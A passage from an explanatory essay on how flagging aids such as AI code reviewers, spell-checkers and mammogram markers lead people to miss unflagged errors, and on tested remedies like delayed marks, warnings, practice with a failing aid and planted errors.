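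The GPT-4 review named fewer than half of the planted problems, and an AI's overlap with human reviewers can be much lower. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT's comments with 447 improvements that people had suggested in real projects. ChatGPT suggested only 10% of these, although about 40% of its additional suggestions were meaningful. Many of the human comments concerned code quality, and ChatGPT found other problems, so the 10% is not the share of bugs it caught. But a reviewer who read only the places ChatGPT mentioned would miss most of what human reviewers considered worth changing.

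### Longer looks at labelled code

Eye tracking can show whether a mark takes attention away from other code, but the most relevant recent experiment labelled code by origin instead of warning about errors. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) asked 32 software professionals to review four Python files of about 77 lines each. Some passages had a coloured background and a note saying that an AI had written them, although people had written all the code. Each passage had the label for some participants but not for others, so the comparison was between identical pieces of code.

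Participants looked longer at labelled passages, particularly complex ones. They looked at a 25-line passage for about 15 seconds (60%) longer when it was labelled. The length of their eye movements within a passage did not change. Khojah and colleagues treat short movements as a sign of close, line-by-line reading, so they concluded that people spent more time on labelled code without reading it more thoroughly.

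The extra time did not necessarily come from the rest of the file, since 15 seconds is 2.5% of the ten minutes participants could spend on each file. The published analysis covers only the passages that could carry a label, but the same recordings could be used to check whether participants spent less time on the other lines when a label was present. The label also included the instruction supposedly given to the AI, and 14 participants used it in their review. Comparing the code with that instruction may account for some of the longer looks.

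The researchers planted faults in both labelled and unlabelled passages but chose not to count how many the participants found. The experiment therefore can't show whether looking longer helped people find faults, or whether the labels made them miss faults elsewhere. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs, but that was a correlation. They also describe an experiment by Bertram and colleagues in which reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when a label attributed the code to a machine. A label can evidently lead people to check something other than the code it marks.

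Participants' accounts did not match the recordings very well. Twenty of the 32 said they had judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria, but some of them gave labelled code extra attention. The interviews in the highlighting study may be unreliable too. Programmers who say they trust unhighlighted code may still read it carefully, and others may neglect it without realising.

### Static-analysis warnings

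Programmers used flagging aids long before they used language models. Static-analysis tools inspect code without running it and warn about problems such as undefined variables and breaches of coding rules. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that these tools may miss errors in a program's logic. Code that produces no warnings can therefore still contain errors, just as a spell-checked text can still contain real words in the wrong place.

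No published experiment appears to measure whether static-analysis warnings make programmers miss more errors on unflagged lines. Research on similar tools has focused on the warnings themselves. *Helpful or Harmful?* cites a study by Steenhoek and colleagues in which 17 professional developers used a security tool on their own companies' code. Only 18% of its alerts were useful without significant problems. Such poor alerts could make people rely less on the absence of an alert, as false alarms did in Wiczorek and colleagues' number-search experiment, but Steenhoek and colleagues did not measure this.

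The newer research on highlighted code and AI review comments has the same gap. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) added risk highlighting to a working review tool and received 55 responses from users, 48 of them negative. Some users complained that it highlighted routine code. The method could also highlight code that had lowered the model's risk estimate for a change, so a highlight did not reliably indicate risk. The researchers used the responses to debug the tool and did not test whether people found more bugs.

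*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a study at a Swedish company that compared an AI review supplied at the start with an assistant that answered questions on request. Developers generally preferred the review at the start, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. As in the spell-checking experiment, preference is a poor guide to how many errors people miss.

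*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for evaluations that compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (October 2026) still relies on Tufano and colleagues' experiment for its claim that AI reviews redirect attention. Researchers comparing people with and without AI would need to score unflagged defects separately to learn whether the flags make people miss them. Those defects should include omissions and contradictions between distant lines. Some should also be errors that the supplied tests don't catch, since a failing test would otherwise alert a programmer who had relied too much on the highlights.

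## Tests of ways to reduce unflagged misses

One remedy is to hide the flags until the person has searched without them, as American regulations require for mammograms. If flags draw attention away from the rest of the image, this delay should reduce unflagged misses. Other remedies change what people know about the aid or have seen it do. Researchers have tested some of these with mammograms and a simulated control room.

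### When the marks appear

Kunar compared three ways of presenting marks, using the 1,000 mammograms and 100 pasted cancers described earlier. In automatic mode, the marks appeared with the image. In confirm mode, participants judged each image without marks, then always saw it again with any marks the aid had placed, and could change their answer. In interactive mode, they judged the image first, then chose whether to check it with the aid. One experiment compared automatic with interactive mode, and another compared automatic with confirm mode. The 20 participants in each experiment used both of its modes.

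Confirm mode worked best overall. Participants missed 21% of cancers with it, compared with 29% in automatic mode, and did not report significantly more cancers on normal images. When the mark was in the wrong place, participants missed far fewer cancers in confirm mode, but when there was no mark, the two modes did not differ significantly (*p* = .14). When the mark was correct, participants missed more cancers in confirm mode (11%) than in automatic mode (6%). Kunar suggests that people who had already judged an image normal sometimes stuck to that judgement even when the mark showed them the cancer.

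Confirm mode could therefore increase total misses if the aid is very good. If the overall rates weight the three kinds of case equally, participants missed about 41% of the cancers that had no correct mark in automatic mode and 26% in confirm mode. But they missed 5 percentage points more of the correctly marked cancers in confirm mode, so it reduces total misses only if the aid correctly marks fewer than about 74% of cancers. If the overall rates count every cancer equally, the limit is about 85%. Either way, an aid that correctly marked 90% of cancers would lead to fewer misses in automatic mode, if people responded to it as they did in this experiment.

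It isn't clear why confirm mode helped with misplaced marks. The second look averaged about half a second, compared with 1.25 seconds for the first, so Kunar doubts that participants searched the image again. They may instead have taken the misplaced mark as a sign that they had overlooked something and changed their answer to "present", which would count as finding the cancer even if they never saw it. But changing answers in response to a mark should also have produced more false reports on normal images with a mark, and it did not. A simpler explanation is that participants found these cancers on the first look, when there was no mark to distract them. The experiment recorded both answers, so comparing them could settle the question.

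Participants missed the most cancers on images with no mark, and confirm mode, which delays the marks, did not clearly reduce these misses. Du-Crow and colleagues had suggested that readers search less thoroughly at first if they expect the aid to catch what they miss. This concern applies mainly to cancers that the aid leaves unmarked, though Kunar takes confirm mode's good overall results as evidence against it. Participants also always had an aid, so the experiment cannot show whether expecting one made their first search less thorough.

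The second look could even undo a correct answer, because a reader who tentatively reports a cancer may withdraw the report after seeing the image again with no mark. Gadala and colleagues' explanation for missed errors among skilled readers predicts this hesitation, and counting the withdrawals would test it. A hospital could prevent such losses by letting readers add reports on the second look but not remove them, though readers could then not correct their own false reports.

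### Marks on request

Participants missed 32% of cancers in interactive mode and 26% in automatic mode, but the rate of false reports on normal images was lower in interactive mode, at 17% rather than 30%. They asked for the marks on only 34% of images. They did not ask significantly more often when a cancer was present, which suggests that they could not tell when they needed help. For cancers with a misplaced mark or no mark, the miss rate did not differ significantly between the two modes.

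Participants' miss rate for cancers was 11 percentage points lower in confirm mode than in interactive mode, but Kunar tested the two modes in separate experiments. She encouraged participants in the confirm-mode experiment to take their time, because many answers in the other experiment had taken less than a fifth of a second. This encouragement probably does not explain the difference, since results in automatic mode, which both experiments tested, were slightly worse with it.

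Two earlier studies had favoured marks on request. In one of the letter-search experiments by Drew, Guthrie and Reback, people clicked on part of the display to get the aid's recommendation for that area. This reduced the harm from incorrect cues when targets were rare. However, as Kunar points out, the researchers compared this design with no aid, not with automatic marks. Hupse and colleagues compared the two kinds of marks on mammograms and found marks on request more effective for detecting masses. But cancers were common in their test set, and readers saw some images more than once.

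Kunar also suggests that the results depend on how often people use the aid. Drew and colleagues awarded points for good performance, which may have encouraged people to consult it. A person who asks for the marks every time is in effect using confirm mode.

Another difference is what people could request. In the letter search, they asked about a particular area, whereas Kunar's participants asked to see any marks on the whole image. In a document, the letter-search design would let readers select a sentence and ask whether it looks doubtful. No shaded passages would distract them, but they would get no help with errors in sentences they didn't think to ask about.

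### Warnings about the aid

A warning takes less time than a second look. Kunar and Watson ran three mammogram experiments with 40 participants each, in which half read a statement about the benefits of the aid's marks and half read a warning.

Participants in the first experiment received a warning that the marks were "likely to cause you to miss a cancer" if used incorrectly. The warning had no significant effect on misses or false reports. In the second experiment, a stronger warning explained that people may rely on the marks and fail to search properly, and that the marks are often wrong. It ended with an instruction to ignore the marks. The comparison group read that the marks had accurately predicted where cancers were, and was told to use them.

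Half the images in the second experiment contained a cancer. People who read the strong warning missed fewer cancers when the mark was in the wrong place (*p* = .04), although the Bayesian evidence for this effect was weak. They also made fewer false reports on normal images with a mark. The warning made no significant difference when an image with a cancer had no mark.

The third experiment used the same warning but a more realistic prevalence, with cancer in only 10% of images. The warning still reduced false reports on marked images, but it no longer significantly reduced misses, even when the mark was in the wrong place.

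Most of the aid's benefit seems to have remained despite the warning. In the second experiment, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many correctly marked cancers they missed, probably because people did not fully follow the instruction to ignore the marks. The warning also did not make people search for longer. Those who were warned averaged 1.6 seconds per image, compared with 1.7 seconds in the group encouraged to use the marks.

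No group received neutral instructions, so part of the difference may come from encouraging one group to rely on the marks rather than from warning the other. The experiments also did not test a warning that some cancers would be unmarked, since both warnings were about the marks.

A more useful warning might state what share of errors the aid misses. If the Bayesian reader from earlier examples believes that the aid flags 95% of errors, learning that the true figure is 80% raises the reader's detection of unflagged errors from 32% to 59%. People may respond less to such a number than the Bayesian reader does, particularly if the aid fails so rarely that they never see it happen.

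### Practice with an aid that fails

People may learn more from watching an aid fail than from reading that it can. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested this with 24 engineering students who monitored a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When a fault occurred, an aid normally sounded an alarm, displayed a diagnosis and recommended what to do. Participants could also check the system themselves by clicking on displays of tank levels and gas flows.

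All the participants learned that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, half of them also experienced the aid missing two of ten faults. They kept a record of the faults they found, and the experimenter used this record to give them feedback. For the other half, the aid reported all ten faults correctly.

In the test that followed, the aid reported the first nine faults and missed the tenth. Among people who had only been told about possible failures, 80% did not respond before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced the aid miss faults in training. These percentages appear to represent 8 of 10 people and 2 of 11. The difference was statistically significant, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because the groups were so small.

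The training also led people to check the system more often when the aid reported nothing wrong. Those who had experienced aid misses checked about 19 times a minute, compared with 14 in the other group. This is good evidence that the training reduced reliance on the aid, because it shows what people did before the fault as well as whether they found it.

The difference in misses had almost disappeared by the thirteenth fault, which the aid also failed to report. On that fault, 22% of people without the special training failed to respond, compared with 18% of those with it. People without the training had apparently learned a similar lesson from experiencing one miss during the test, a lesson editors and radiologists seldom get at work.

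The training affected only how people responded to aid misses. On the last fault, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of participants followed it. People who had experienced aid misses were about as likely to follow it as the others. Bahner and colleagues compare this with an earlier experiment in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. That training made people check later diagnoses more carefully, but an exploratory analysis found no increase in checking when the aid was silent.

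An editor who learns that many flags are wrong may therefore check flags more carefully and still skim the unflagged text. To discourage skimming, training should include errors that the aid has failed to flag. Less accurate "threat" signals did stop people from relying on "no threat" signals in Wiczorek and colleagues' study, but the failures there were different. A false alarm raises doubts about whether the aid can detect a threat, and therefore about its "no threat" signals, whereas a wrong diagnosis concerns the cause of a fault that the aid has correctly detected.

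*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, however, concludes that simple practice cannot overcome complacency and that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Manzey co-wrote both this review and the spacecraft study. Their findings are compatible if training can reduce these errors without eliminating them. Practice with an aid that works every time could also increase trust, whereas Bahner and colleagues made the aid fail.

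How long the benefit lasts is less clear, because participants trained and took the test in the same session. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that failures affected people more strongly than good performance did. The lesson could plausibly last through a run of correct alarms, but someone who uses a reliable aid every day may need reminders.

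### Planting errors among unflagged items

One way to give reminders is to plant known targets in ordinary work. Airport security systems do this by inserting pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags and showing the screener afterwards whether they found them. Planting targets makes them more common and gives people feedback they would otherwise lack. To reduce reliance on an aid, at least some planted targets should be ones it doesn't flag. If it flags them all, finding them will only increase people's trust in it.

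In the earlier example of 1,000 lines, the aid leaves 4 errors among 935 unflagged lines. The Bayesian reader mistakenly assumes that the aid flags 95% of errors, so it expects only one unflagged error and finds 32% of the four. Planting three more errors in the unflagged text would raise the number it expects to four and its detection rate to 59%. On average, it would find one more of the real errors but also wrongly query about 29 more sound lines.

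Planting 18 errors instead of three would raise detection to 84%, the same as with no aid. The reader would find about one more real error but wrongly query about 113 more sound lines. The example assumed that missing an error does as much harm as 49 wrong queries, so planting the first three errors is worthwhile but planting the other 15 is not. Planted errors can therefore correct for too little searching, but they can also make people search too much.

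This calculation covers only the reader's standard of evidence. Planted errors might also discourage people from stopping too soon, but they are unlikely to solve the problem completely. Kunar and Watson note that the tendency to miss rare targets has persisted through many attempts to reduce it. The software would also have to remove any planted errors the reader missed, about three of the 18 in the example, before anyone published the text or ran the code.

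Researchers can also plant errors to measure how well people check unflagged text. If editors find 30 of 50 planted errors, their detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 74%. The estimate is useful only if the planted errors resemble the ones the aid misses. Obvious typing errors would reveal little about how often editors overlook a plausible but wrong date. Evans and colleagues' study with an inserted cancer shows that researchers can take such measurements during clinical work.

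### Showing what the aid has not checked

Another remedy is to mark the passages that the aid skipped. In the earlier variation on the example, the aid skipped 250 of the 1,000 lines, and those lines contained five errors. If the Bayesian reader treats the skipped lines as checked, it finds about 59% of the errors in them. If a grey background shows that they were skipped, the reader returns to its unaided standard and finds 84%. On average, it then finds about one more error and wrongly queries about 30 more sound lines, which is a reasonable exchange by the same standard.

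The grey background would not help readers find errors the aid missed in the lines it checked, and it might make them miss more. If grey means "not checked", readers can infer that a line without it was checked, and may trust that line more, as people seemed to do with the "Cancer Absent" messages in Patterson and Kunar's experiments.

The headline experiment with "TRUE" stamps came close to testing such a display, because the stamps let people work out which headlines were unchecked. Those headlines lost their extra credibility. Google's double-check highlights allow a similar inference, but someone used to a spell-checker could easily assume that a statement with no highlight has passed the check.

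A test of these displays would need errors in both checked and skipped text. If it included errors only in skipped text, it would measure the benefit of the grey background but not the possible increase in misses in checked text.

### Which causes the remedies address

Confirm mode mainly addresses attention drawn to the flag. It clearly helped when a flag was in the wrong place, but did not clearly help when the image had no flag. This makes sense if a misplaced flag does harm by distracting people, while a missing flag does harm in some other way, such as by raising their standard of evidence or leading them to expect that the aid will catch what they overlook.

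Warnings address people's trust in the aid but may do little to reduce distraction. Kunar and Watson suggest that people kept responding to the marks, even when told to ignore them, because conspicuous marks attract attention automatically. They propose considering an aid that reports only whether a cancer may be present, without marking its location. This would remove the distraction, but Patterson and Kunar's later experiments suggest that people can still rely on the aid when it doesn't report a possible cancer.

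Practice in which the aid misses some errors addresses that reliance more directly, and the spacecraft experiment is the strongest evidence that a remedy can reduce misses when an aid gives no signal. But its participants were monitoring instruments, not searching an image or reading a text. They knew which displays to check, whereas an editor may reread a sentence several times without recognising that it is wrong.

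Requiring people to inspect everything should keep them from stopping too soon, but it cannot ensure that they take in what they see. In the spacecraft experiment, about 20% of the people who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at all the information they needed to reject it. Manzey and colleagues say one cause of such errors is looking without seeing. Editors could likewise miss errors even if a document program made them scroll through every paragraph.

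The prose and code experiments described earlier provide little evidence on these remedies. The prose experiments tested a lower threshold and "verified" tags, but not delayed flags or practice with errors the aid misses. Gadala and colleagues warned all participants that the spell-checker could make mistakes, so their experiment cannot show whether the warning helped. The Swedish company's comparison of AI code reviews supplied at the start with those supplied on request covered developers' preferences, but not the bugs they missed.

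Delaying the flags would probably add more time in a document than in Kunar's experiment, where the second look took half a second. An editor would have to read the whole text carefully before seeing any flags, which would lose much of the time the aid was supposed to save. Researchers could measure this trade-off by randomly assigning editors to see the flags either at the start or after finishing a first draft of their corrections. Saving the first drafts would show which errors editors found without flags, and whether they later undid any correct changes because the aid had not flagged the original words.
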